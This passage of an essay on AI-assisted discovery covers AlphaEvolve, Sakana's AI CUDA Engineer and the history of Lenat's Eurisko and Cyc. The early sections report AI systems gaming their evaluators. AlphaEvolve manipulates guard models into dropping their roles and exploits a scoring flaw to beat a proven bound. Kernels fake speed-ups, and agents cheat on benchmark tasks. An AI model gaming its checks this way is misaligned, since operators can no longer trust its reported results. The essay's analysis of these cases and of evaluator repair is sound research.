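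An experiment by Georgiev and colleagues shows that tampering isn't a reliable test for drawing the line without mentioning Lenat's purpose, even though it separates H59, which tampered with records, from the fleets, which obeyed the rules. They invented a logic puzzle with three doors that hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that put two yes-or-no questions to three guards and then chose a door. The guards, played by cheap language models, lied or told the truth according to fixed rules.

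AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guaranteed $110 if the guards followed their rules. The strategy earned only $83 on average, because the convoluted questions often confused the models playing the guards. AlphaEvolve tried simpler wording and then began to manipulate the models. It finally earned the full $110 every time with a message that got a guard to drop its role and tell the truth.

The evaluator scored a correct solution lower than a trick. The trick was a cheat as an answer to the logic puzzle, but it might have been the more useful result for someone who wanted to know how to get reliable answers from a weak language model. The operator has to find out how a result got its score, but whether the result is a discovery also depends on what the operator wanted.

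### A score better than the possible best

Georgiev and colleagues also asked AlphaEvolve to find graphs (networks of points joined by edges) with as few triangles as possible for any given number of edges. Alexander Razborov had already proved what the minimum is, so the problem tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it.

AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each one as a dot, according to its share of possible edges and its share of possible triangles. It then joined neighbouring dots with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area earned a better score. The mathematicians noticed a mistake when the area came out smaller than Razborov's theorem allows.

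The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two real graphs can pass below it, through combinations of edges and triangles that no graph can have. For example, a graph with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, and one with two-thirds of the edges can have as few as 22.2% of all possible triangles. Midway between them, at 58.3% of the edges, the line gives 11.1% of the triangles, but the true minimum, from Razborov's formula, is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve had placed its graphs where the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

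The repair relied on the facts that removing edges never adds triangles, and that adding edges raises the share of triangles by at most three times the rise in the share of edges. Each graph therefore sets an upper limit on the minimum share of triangles at both lower and higher shares of edges. The new evaluator measured the area below all these limits. In the example, the limit at the midpoint is 22.2%, which is too high. Adding more graphs can only lower it, and never below the true value. AlphaEvolve then found the correct curve.

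The mathematicians caught this error quickly because they knew the answer, but on an open problem they could have mistaken an impossible score for a new record.

### The CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company reported that the kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they did not do what the company said; the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation.

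Sakana AI apologised and said that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, according to an update to the news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Researchers at Stanford created the benchmark, KernelBench. *KernelBench v0.1*, a repaired version from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists common ways to cheat the benchmark. In one, a kernel did no work and the evaluator accepted a result that the kernel had not computed.

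Later that year the company's researchers ran a new version of the system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and got an average speed of 3.13 times the baseline (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). When they excluded the flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times, shrinking the apparent gain by about three-quarters. Some cheating kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

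Their new evaluator tests each kernel from different starting states and measures its running time in several ways. They also used language models to screen kernels for errors before the full tests. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time, which is accurate enough to save effort but too unreliable to decide whether a kernel is correct.

Repairing the evaluator did not remove the bad results it had marked correct. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares newer kernels with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000. Sorting the archive by score had put the kernels that most needed checking at the top. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked correct, checked it for cheating, and moved to the next fastest if it failed.

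### Would a better evaluator be enough?

If bad evaluators cause these failures, a good enough evaluator might make the operator unnecessary. This is largely true for proofs. In one project, AlphaEvolve found a new construction in geometry and Google's Deep Think model proved it worked. Another AI system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to judge whether the argument was sound. The proof for a harder version of the problem was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

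A strict evaluator can also be too slow to use throughout a search, but it can be saved for the final result. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve used ordinary arithmetic, with rounding errors, to search for a better bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. A separate program then recalculated the final result with exact fractions, rounding where necessary in the direction that could not make the bound look better than it was.

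Outside mathematics, evaluators are often weaker. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models could cheat on 323 (16%). People usually fix such tasks by hand after someone notices a problem. Zhong and colleagues automated part of this work with a loop that looks for exploits and fixes the evaluator. This saves labour, but someone still has to specify what counts as doing the task properly.

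*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) accepts that a reliable verifier gives strong grounds for belief, but points out that this works only in fields that have one. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can establish that a statement is true but not whether it is interesting. If AM had repeatedly proved that 2 is the only even prime, or that any set intersected with the empty set is empty, a checker would have accepted the proof each time.

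Eurisko tried to measure how interesting a concept was by how useful it had been. It scored a concept's value as part of its own knowledge partly by how many interesting analogies it had built from the concept and how many changes to the concept had been fruitful. But Eurisko also determined which analogies were interesting and which changes were fruitful, so a mistake in those judgments could reinforce itself. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because the rules of logic don't depend on what the program has already found.

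Better evaluators change the operator's job. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics, interpret what AlphaEvolve finds, and prove general results from it. The operator then makes more of the judgements before the run, when a mistake is easy to fix but no strange results have yet revealed it.

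An evaluator can work exactly as its designer intended and still rule out the best discoveries. Lenat observed that a program testing its ideas in a simulator built on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws, or Lagrange's version of them, but never Einstein's. Einstein's theory would score lower wherever its predictions differed from Newton's, and only someone with evidence from outside the simulator could know that the simulator was wrong.

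## Adding common knowledge by hand in Cyc

In 1984 Lenat left Eurisko and started Cyc, a project to write down what almost everybody knows. He had earlier blamed his programs' stalls on a shortage of heuristics and on a poor match between ideas and the code that represented them. Cyc was based on a different explanation, that AM and Eurisko had too little knowledge of the world to keep learning.

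Lenat wrote *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of expert systems. They write that they had expected processor time to be Eurisko's ultimate limit, and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations. They concluded instead that such a program needs a large share of "consensus reality", the knowledge that people assume everyone else has, such as the fact that water flows downhill.

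### The argument for broad knowledge

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A program does a difficult task well mainly because it has specific knowledge of that task.
2. To cope with unfamiliar situations, it also needs general knowledge to fall back on and knowledge of distant subjects for analogies.
3. A program that knows little learns slowly.
4. People can write down enough common knowledge in about a decade.
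5. People should therefore enter knowledge by hand until the program can learn faster from text, and the program should turn to discovery when it reaches the limits of what people know.

Lenat and Feigenbaum were most confident about specific knowledge and least confident about the timetable.

Their main evidence for specific knowledge was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the number of possible structures fell with each kind of chemical knowledge that the programmers added:

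| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| The limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| The number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR spectra | 1 |

Getting the same saving from hardware alone would take about 43 million processors. But NMR is a separate way of measuring a molecule, so the last step added new evidence as well as new knowledge. Dendral was also looking for one right answer, so the example is less informative about a search like AM's, in which the program has to decide what is worth looking for.

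The case for general knowledge came from the way expert systems fail. A skin disease program might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. If somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would realise that the machine can still handle large parts, but that small ones might fall through. A typical scheduling program can't infer this because it has only one level of detail built in.

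The premise about learning explains why the programs stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum compare AM and Eurisko to a campfire that dies out because it is small and too far from the nearest trees. They thought the programs probably had enough methods, but started with so little knowledge that it was hard to tell which new generalisations would be useful.

AM's record fits this explanation only if breadth of knowledge matters more than quantity, because AM's results got worse even as it added concepts. The new concepts all came from the same small part of mathematics, so they did not broaden its knowledge.

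Eurisko's record is mixed evidence on whether a discovery program needs common knowledge. In chip design, it lacked the researchers' knowledge of what a factory could build. In the game Traveller, however, it used only concepts about that game and still beat experienced players. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe no experiment in which the same program was given more common knowledge and then ran longer before stalling.

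They based the timetable on three rough estimates, each of which came to about a million concepts:

- A one-volume encyclopedia has 30,000 articles, and each might need 30 concepts.
- A Japanese dictionary project planned for 200,000 words in each of a few languages.
- Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, allowed for four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 20% to 50% of the million would be enough. They estimated that entering the whole million would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

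The order of the stages follows from how fast each method adds knowledge. People enter knowledge at a fairly constant rate, but a program should learn faster as it knows more. Reading is quicker than rediscovering what others have written, until the program reaches the frontier of human knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed that hand entry and reading would each take about a decade.

The plan therefore depends on when the program starts learning concepts faster than people enter them. Entering a million concepts in ten years means entering 100,000 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the program could learn 20% as much as it already knew. It would match the people once it had 500,000 concepts, half the planned total. At 2% a year, it would need 5 million, five times as many as Lenat and Feigenbaum expected to enter. They had not measured this rate, and argued that the way to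 find out was to build the system.

### Smith's reply

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, replied to a longer version of the paper in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum went straight from broad claims about knowledge to plans for a database, without a theory of what knowledge is. An encyclopedia informs its readers because they already understand the world it describes, and storing its contents in a computer doesn't give the computer that understanding. Smith also argued that much of what people know depends on their situation and on taking part in the world, so nobody can write it all down as explicit facts.

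The Cyc team had noticed part of this problem in expert systems. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the first paper on the project, gives a medical rule that uses the terms AskedInInterview and Has. The rule makes sense to a person who knows about doctors and patients, but the program would treat it the same way if it read "if F083(A, B, C) gives D, conclude F002(B, C)".

Their remedy was to connect each term to a large network of others, so that AskedInInterview would be a kind of questioning, which is a kind of communication, and so on. Smith's objection applies to the network too, because someone could replace every name in it with a code number without changing any of the connections.

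This is a serious objection to the claim that Cyc would understand what it stored, but a weaker one to the claim that broad knowledge helps a search. A program can use connections to choose better options without understanding them, just as Eurisko designed winning warships without understanding war.

### Entering an encyclopedia

The team planned to begin with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, chosen to be as different in kind as possible. For each article, they would:

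1. enter the facts it states
2. move each fact to the most general concept for which it holds
3. enter whatever the writer assumed that readers already knew
4. enter whatever a reader has to infer between one sentence and the next
5. write questions that anyone who had read the article should be able to answer, and add what was missing if Cyc got one wrong

Their first article was about coke, the fuel made by heating coal without air. It says that people use coke to extract metal from ore, but not why. To explain this, the team had to add that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials. It follows that metal is worth more than either coke or ore. Lenat and colleagues were surprised by how much common sense concerned economics and human motives.

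The Cyc team found less to add between sentences, except in historical articles. For example, a reader who learns that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened will infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. The team traced the second inference to more general facts, such as that news about famous people spreads widely and that their rivals take a special interest in it. They then drew up a hierarchy of human goals to explain why people pass on news at all.

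Moving facts to more general concepts saved work later. The entry for irrigation at first included a long description of how water gets to the crops. The team moved almost all of it to the concept of transporting, leaving only details such as pipes, ditches and pumps. They could then add evaporation, moving clouds and rain quickly, because each is a kind of transporting with its own starting point, destination and source of energy.

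Somebody also had to work out what a fact meant before Cyc could store it. The team identified six possible meanings of the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings could be small in absolute terms, for example, or small compared with the bird's other parts. The article meant that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of other water birds.

After these first articles, 10 to 50 lightly trained people would enter the remaining 99% of the encyclopedia. For each new entry, they would copy a similar one and change the details, as Lenat had done when he made the entry for Traveller's energy gun from the one for a missile. The entry for Britannia metal, for example, could start as a copy of the one for pewter. Copying would help people use each slot consistently, and Cyc would check new entries against rules, such as the rule that every example of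 a concept must satisfy its definition.

Lenat had supervised Eurisko mainly by judging what it produced overnight. In Cyc, people did most of their work before the program could produce anything, and its mistakes usually meant that they had left something out.

### Tracing a mistake to its source

One of the first mistakes came from the article on coke, which describes coke as hard. The team entered this as "hardness: High". When they tried to answer questions using the entry, they noticed it was too broad. Coke is hard compared with coal, but not compared with steel or diamonds, and the entry recorded no comparison.

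The team first replaced the slot with one for relative hardness, which recorded that coke is hard for a solid fuel, and did the same for porosity. The two new slots soon took up a large part of the entry, a sign that the team should state the idea more generally. They then made a slot for relative size or degree of any kind, so the same repair would also work for wings, weights and prices.

This repair required people to think of a question that exposed the fault, recognise that the missing information was a comparison, and see that the problem was not limited to hardness. Eurisko could split a slot when its own records showed that the contents had different formats, but the format of "High" was correct, so this method would not have caught the fault.

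Lenat and colleagues use the medical rule to show how broad knowledge could reduce this work. The rule is that if the doctor asks about a symptom and the patient says yes, the patient has it. This can fail if the patient lies, perhaps about drug use or a family history of insanity. The builders of an ordinary expert system would add exceptions one at a time as they found wrong diagnoses. They would probably overlook some, and would have to revise the list as social attitudes changed.

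In Cyc, the person entering the rule would link the doctor's question to the general concept of questioning. Cyc could then look up what has to be true for a question and answer to work. The listener must understand the speaker, the speaker must want to convey the message, and both must remember it accurately. Cyc could reverse each of these conditions to get a possible exception:

- The patient did not understand the question.
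- The doctor did not really want to ask it.
- The doctor misunderstood the answer.
- The patient did not want to tell the truth.
- The patient remembered wrongly.
- The doctor misremembered what the answer meant.

Cyc could also judge the second of these unlikely, because doctors provide a service to their patients. The list is still incomplete. A deaf patient might not hear the question, and the doctor might take silence for "I don't know". To cover this case, someone would have to enter more about how conversations begin. Each extra layer of detail adds exceptions, but they become rarer, so the team had to decide when to stop.

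Adding a missing fact is safer than deleting a bad rule, as Lenat did with Eurisko, because it removes nothing that might prove useful later. But the new fact can interact with everything already in Cyc, so the team planned to go back to earlier articles from time to time and check that Cyc still answered the old questions correctly.

### Contexts and faster inference

Many facts are true in one setting and false in another. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued in 1987 that a large knowledge base needs to be consistent only within each part, since physicists made progress for decades with conflicting wave and particle models of light.

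Each of these parts, called a microtheory, is a set of statements that share assumptions, such as a date, a place or somebody's beliefs. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of standing up and cheering to show approval, which is good advice at a football game but not at a lecture. A person who finds a statement too broad can move it to a narrower context instead of deleting it. The person then has to choose the right context, and the program has to work out which conclusions from one context also hold in another.

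Speed was a separate problem. Lenat and Marcus explain that general methods of reasoning are much too slow in a logical language that can express everything people can say in English. Lenat and Feigenbaum had pointed out that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. A program making a million inferences a second could try them all in less than 12 days, but with 30 million entries it would need more than 28 years.

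Guha and Lenat describe Cyc's solution in *Cyc: A Midterm Report* (1990). People write knowledge in one general logical language, and the program translates it into forms that suit special-purpose modules, each of which handles one common kind of inference quickly. For example, if a valve is part of an engine and the engine is part of a car, then the valve is part of the car. A module for this kind of relation can reach that conclusion by following the chain, while a general method would have to search Cyc's whole knowledge base for the right rule and facts.

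The need for these modules weakens another claim from 1987, that an intelligent program would need no sophisticated new control structure. Lenat and Feigenbaum had put off the problem of finding relevant knowledge until the knowledge base was large enough to study the problem. They could reply that a strategy for finding knowledge is also knowledge, but people still had to supply that strategy. A broader program also has more knowledge to search through, although it may have more to learn from.

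### How large Cyc became

Some published figures for Cyc count concepts, such as coke, while others count assertions, which are separate statements about a concept. One concept can have many assertions, so the planned million concepts can't be compared directly with later totals of assertions.

| Date | Size | Labour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 plan | 30,000 encyclopedia articles | About 150 person-years | Not given |
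| 1987 estimate | Under a million concepts | About 200 person-years | About $50 million |
| 1995 | About 100,000 concepts and a million assertions | About 100 person-years | Not given |
| 2017 | About 24.5 million assertions | Well over 1,000 person-years | Not given |
| 2025 retrospective | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years | $200 million |

The 1995 figures come from Lenat (1995). The last row comes from an essay by Yuxi Liu, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Copeland's *CYC* gives the initial budget as $50 million, which is what Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated for the whole job.

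By 1995 the team had used about half of the labour estimated in 1987 but had entered only about a tenth of the planned million concepts. They had entered 1,000 concepts per person-year instead of the planned 5,000. They were less far behind than these figures suggest, because they had always expected the first articles to take longest and thought that 200,000 to 500,000 concepts might be enough.

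The totals also allow a rough answer to a question Lenat and Feigenbaum had left open, whether hand entry would speed up or slow down as Cyc grew. People added about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 after that. If the counts are comparable, the rate rose by about half while the number of assertions grew thirtyfold. This is a modest gain for a method that was supposed to get easier with every entry. However, some of the labour went into software and customers' projects, so the true rate of entry could have been higher.

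In 1985, Lenat and colleagues also proposed checking whether the project was stalling by tracking how many new common-sense concepts each new article required. At the time, each one required dozens. They expected this to fall to about one concept for every ten articles after the first few thousand articles. If it did not, they would have to reconsider how they organised the knowledge. Cyc's total size doesn't show whether the rate fell, because the knowledge base could also grow by adding specialised facts.

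### The planned return to discovery

Lenat and colleagues intended Cyc to make its own discoveries, largely by analogy. For example, if Cyc's knowledge base likened treating a disease to fighting a war, bacteria would correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If Cyc had a rule about using infiltrators against an enemy but no medical equivalent, it could propose one. It could also create new slots this way, such as a soldier's susceptibility to weapons, based on a bacterium's susceptibility to drugs. The 1985 paper suggests running Cyc overnight to look for interesting analogies, as Lenat had done with Eurisko.

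Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough common knowledge, people could teach it in the usual ways, with carefully graded readings and thought-provoking questions. Ten years into the project, people were still entering knowledge by hand, and Lenat described automatic learning and language understanding as "free-lunch tactics" that the team had avoided.

Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc in the 1990s, lists a 2015 paper on forming hypotheses from reading and later papers on using machine learning to control Cyc's search. But reading never replaced hand entry as the main source of Cyc's knowledge, and the project did not return to open-ended discovery. Liu writes that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came.

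Money may have been part of the reason. Reed (2008), in *Seeking CYC critiques*, writes that Cycorp, as he had known it in 2006, depended mostly on government research contracts and used them to add facts and rules a few at a time. He says it had no money of its own for improvements that no sponsor wanted. Such a company would find it hard to pay for long runs with no set target, like those Lenat had done with AM and Eurisko.

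Cyc found practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Lucid, a company selling access to it. Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a system to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to explain why it had chosen each one. After 32 years of hand entry, people still had to add new information to Cyc for this project.

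Outsiders had trouble judging any of this because Cyc was proprietary. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, never managed to use Cyc but considered it "a magnificent experiment" (Wolfram, 2023, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*). *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that its ideas may have failed to spread because the system was closed.

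The outcome is strong evidence against the timetable and fairly strong evidence against hand entry as a way to start automatic learning. It is weaker evidence about whether broad knowledge would have kept Eurisko from stalling. To test that, somebody would have had to run a discovery program with and without Cyc's knowledge and compare when each run stalled.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Eurisko and Cyc

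In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, debated how suddenly AI might surpass people. They drew different lessons from Lenat's career. Yudkowsky suggested that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and said that Lenat had since been "wasting his life on Cyc". He thought Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a search space.

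Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own theory, which was the reason for Cyc and which Hanson found quite plausible. Yudkowsky replied only with the titles of five of his earlier essays. In December Hanson responded with a post called "I Heart Cyc". He wrote that Lenat had learned from Eurisko that researchers overrate the design of AI systems, and that the systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He argued that anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take seriously the lessons Lenat drew from it.

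The first essay on Yudkowsky's list, "Artificial Addition", describes hypothetical engineers who don't understand arithmetic and try to build a calculator by storing separate facts, such as that seven plus six is thirteen. No matter how many facts they store, the machine won't be able to add, because it lacks the procedure that produces those facts.

Yudkowsky and Lenat therefore agreed that Eurisko lacked knowledge, but disagreed about what kind. The comparison with addition is unfair to parts of Cyc. The team wanted general facts about communication because such facts could produce exceptions that nobody had listed. But people also had to supply the general facts, and the comparison fits that problem well. Lenat and Feigenbaum doubted that common sense has a short procedure that covers every case, as arithmetic does, and considered the hope for such a secret ingredient wishful thinking.

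Hanson's argument from Lenat's experience is somewhat persuasive, since no one else had watched Eurisko for thousands of hours. But by 1987 Lenat had drawn at least three different lessons from the same runs, so his experience supports the claim that the programs stalled more strongly than it supports any one of his explanations.

### Broad knowledge from text

Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in 1987 that learning would not be an effective way to reach the stage where learning speeds up, so people would have to build the first large knowledge base by hand. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among wishful thoughts. Developers have since given language models broad knowledge by training very large neural networks on text, without anything like Cyc's hand-made starting point.

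*A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) credits neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs (large networks of linked facts) with much of the progress on many of Cyc's original purposes, such as translation, speech understanding and finding information. It also says the growing importance of knowledge graphs is in line with Lenat's early vision.

The success of language models is evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but it partly supports Lenat's view that Eurisko lacked broad knowledge. AlphaEvolve's discoveries and Claude's attack on the AES cipher both relied on language models that already had such knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted that breadth would come before discovery.

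This isn't a clean test of the diagnosis, because the newer systems differ from Eurisko in many other ways. They have far more computing power, and AlphaEvolve also has a fixed goal and an outside evaluator. Broad knowledge also didn't prevent stalls, since Claude at first leaned toward giving up on AES. Its broad knowledge may even have contributed to the stall, if Claude had learned from text that such problems are usually hopeless.

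In 2023, Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc, which can show each step of its reasoning and where each fact came from. They wrote that language models produced plausible answers without reliable reasoning. For example, ChatGPT had told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

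Mathematicians already use a version of this combination when they pair a language model with the proof checker Lean. Lean needs no common sense, because the axioms and definitions state everything a proof may use. Outside mathematics, a checker would need some of the everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted Cyc to have.

Mistakes were also easier to locate in Cyc than in a language model. The Cyc team had to enter almost all of the system's knowledge, but they could trace a wrong answer about coke to one slot and change it. A language model has no single entry for the hardness of coke, so its operator usually has to change the instructions, train it further or check its answers by other means.

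## Who gets the credit for a guided discovery

People entered almost all of Cyc's knowledge by hand, so they deserve most of the credit for its correct answers. The credit for the Traveller win is harder to divide. Eurisko designed the fleet, but Lenat had described the game to it and reviewed its work each morning. In his main 1983 paper, he put the split at "60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and said the significant point was that neither could have won alone.

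Others have divided the credit differently. Johnson writes that Eurisko designed the fleet on principles it discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor", which suggests a share well above 40%. A commenter in the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* thinks even Lenat's estimate of 40% is probably too generous to Eurisko, because he was trying to promote his software.

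These people could agree on every fact about the win and still give different percentages, because credit might mean a share of the labour or of the ideas, or it might depend on what each party could have done alone.

### Three readings of 60/40

Suppose Lenat meant that he did 60% of the work. Eurisko's fleet design took 1,300 hours of processor time. Entering the game's concepts took Lenat roughly 33 hours, judging by the one interval on record, and he carried out a little over a hundred reviews. If each review took an hour, he spent about 140 hours on the game. His share then depends on how much of the time he spent writing Eurisko should count too:

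| Lenat's work counted | Hours | Lenat's share |
|---|---|---|
| Entering concepts and reviewing results | 140 | 10% |
| The same, plus one working year on the program | 2,140 | 62% |
| The same, plus five working years on the program | 10,140 | 89% |

The middle row comes close to Lenat's figure, but the choice of exactly one year is arbitrary. Processor hours are also a poor unit to compare with a person's hours. On a machine ten times as fast, Eurisko would have run the same simulated battles in 130 hours, and Lenat's share in the top row would have risen from 10% to 52% without any change in what either contributed.

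Counting ideas is no easier, because the result depends on which ideas are counted. Lenat supplied the 146 concepts and the starting fleet, while Eurisko supplied most of what made the winning fleet unusual, such as the large number of small ships and the tiny one that nothing could hit. Some ideas also had no single author. Eurisko produced designs that it might have discarded if Lenat had not noticed their value.

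The remaining way to divide the credit is by what Lenat and Eurisko could each have done alone. If neither could have won without the other, removing either one would have meant losing. Each is then responsible for 100% of the win, and the shares add up to 200%.

Game theorists have a standard way to make such shares add up to 100%, called the Shapley value. It imagines the parties joining one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order. Let L be Lenat's chance of winning alone and E be Eurisko's, and assume that together they were certain to win. If Lenat joins first, he adds L. If he joins second, he raises the chance from E to 1. His share is the average:

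Lenat's share = ½ × (L + 1 − E)

If L and E are both zero, the split is 50/50. A 60/40 split requires L to be 20 percentage points above E, for example a 25% chance for Lenat and 5% for Eurisko. By this method, Lenat's two statements conflict if he meant that neither had any chance alone, but not if he meant that each would probably have lost alone.

Eurisko's chance alone, E, also depends on the deadline. Lenat thought Eurisko would eventually have corrected the flaws he caught, but not quickly, and the tournament was a month away. If it had been a year away, E might have been 50%, and Lenat's share would fall to about 38% if his own chance alone stayed at 25%.

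Lenat gave no calculation for the 60/40 split, which was probably a rough impression. Of the three readings, the comparison with working alone is the most useful to an operator because it shows what a search would lose without intervention. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to run the search both with and without intervention.

### Contributions outside the run

Lenat reports that AM made its discoveries in unguided runs, which might seem to give AM all the credit. But a person can contribute a great deal before a run starts or after it ends. Lenat did so by:

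- choosing the starting concepts
- writing heuristics with known discoveries in mind
- choosing which runs to publish
- naming the results
- developing some of the results by hand

*Evaluating AM* (1978), a computer file of a chapter from Lenat's thesis, raises the problem of what to judge. AM had no goal, so a critic could judge its results, the quality of the path it took, or the difference between what it started with and what it ended with. The last option has the advantage of excluding what Lenat supplied, but only if the critic can identify all of it.

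The starting concepts are easy to identify because Lenat listed them. They mattered a great deal, since when he removed equality, AM never reached numbers. It is harder to see what he put into the heuristics. In his thesis, Lenat explains how to analyse a discovery by working backwards. To explain prime numbers, he assumes a rule about studying extreme cases, which reduces the problem to discovering "divisors of". A rule about studying inverses then reduces that to discovering multiplication. The analysis continues until it reaches ideas the researcher already had.

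Lenat suggests collecting rules by working backwards from many discoveries, adding a new rule whenever necessary, and then running the rules forwards from a basic set of concepts. He describes AM as doing this. A person who works backwards from primes will end up with rules that lead to primes. Lenat also warns that an author might encode such knowledge unconsciously, so his honest account of the method doesn't show how much of the result he had built in.

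A discovery that the program's author did not expect is therefore better evidence that the program deserves credit. AM found the primes using a rule that Lenat had illustrated with the primes. The same rule led AM to maximally divisible numbers, which Lenat thought were a waste of time. He had never heard of them, so he could hardly have written the rule to reach them.

Choosing which run to publish can also make a program look more reliable than it is. The thesis includes a summary of "a good run", a trace that Lenat labels "nice" and another that he labels "unadulterated". Suppose a program reaches the primes in one run out of five. Somebody who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to print. The printed run would be genuine, but readers would need to know the number of failures to judge how reliable the program is.

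Even naming a concept could have influenced what AM worked on next. The commenter who doubted Eurisko's 40% points out that one of AM's rules raised the priority of any task involving something the user had recently mentioned. If AM treated naming a concept as a mention, an operator who typed "primes" also raised the priority of tasks involving primes.

Lenat's work on the results after a run is easier to separate, because he described it. He writes that AM discovered no mathematics that was new to humanity "purely on its own", although it inspired a couple of new results. He thought that a person and AM together could sometimes do better research than either alone, and compared this with two earlier cases:

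- Guard and Eastman noticed an intermediate result of their theorem-proving program, SAM, and recognised it as a significant result in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. Mathematicians call it SAM's lemma.
- Gelernter thought of a neat new proof about isosceles triangles while giving a lecture on how his geometry program might prove the theorem.

SAM produced the statement named after it, and people recognised its value. Gelernter's program only gave him a reason to think about the problem in a certain way, and did not produce the proof. AM contributed more to the theory of maximally divisible numbers than either program did to its result, because AM defined the numbers, selected them for study and found a regularity before Lenat took over.

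### What the name "Numbers" added

AM called its numbers something like "bags of T's" until Lenat renamed them. Haase points out that Lenat also supplied the link between these bags and other collections of the same size. This affects who gets the credit, because the new name carried a meaning that AM lacked.

Haase considers the reply that this is only a philosophical complaint. If people can treat AM's rows of T's as numbers without ever going wrong, it may not matter who supplied the interpretation. The reply has some force, because pooling (T T) and (T T T) gives a row of five T's whatever anyone calls it. AM's later discoveries about multiplication and divisors depended on how the rows behaved, and would still have been true if the name had been changed back.

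But the name "numbers" made AM's achievement look larger. A reader who sees "AM discovered numbers" will assume that AM could use the concept as a person can, for example to recognise that three apples and three days have something in common. Under Lenat's more modest definition, AM had discovered a concept if it had defined it as a separate thing and decided that it was worth investigating. By that standard AM did discover numbers, and Lenat deserves the credit for recognising what they were.

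An operator can check for this effect by replacing every name with a code and seeing what the program can do without them. AM's operations on its numbers would still work, but the link between those numbers and collections of real things would disappear.

### Ritchie and Hanna's criticism

Researchers could not easily check any of this from what Lenat had published. In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave other researchers no stable base to build on. Their example was AM, whose performance was impressive but whose techniques were obscure.

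Lenat drafted a reply in October 1982, almost two years before their article appeared in print. He dealt with their detailed questions one by one:

| Ritchie and Hanna's difficulty with the thesis | Lenat's answer |
|---|---|
| How did AM store and use the rules that suggest new tasks? | They were in one long list, and AM ran them all when the best task's priority fell too low. Their location had changed from month to month. |
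| Some headings did not match where the program kept the rules. | They were right, and some of the headings were sloppy. |
| How could a rule depend on what other rules had already tried? | AM ran the relevant rules in order, then ran them all again, and kept a detailed record of its work on the current task. |
| What did it mean that rules were blended together in the code? | They had misunderstood him, but the 243 rules in the thesis were only about 150 in the program, some of them very big. |
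| Important steps were obscure, and Lenat had called some of them hacks. | The hacks contained knowledge about writing Lisp code, and none of it was specific to mathematics. |

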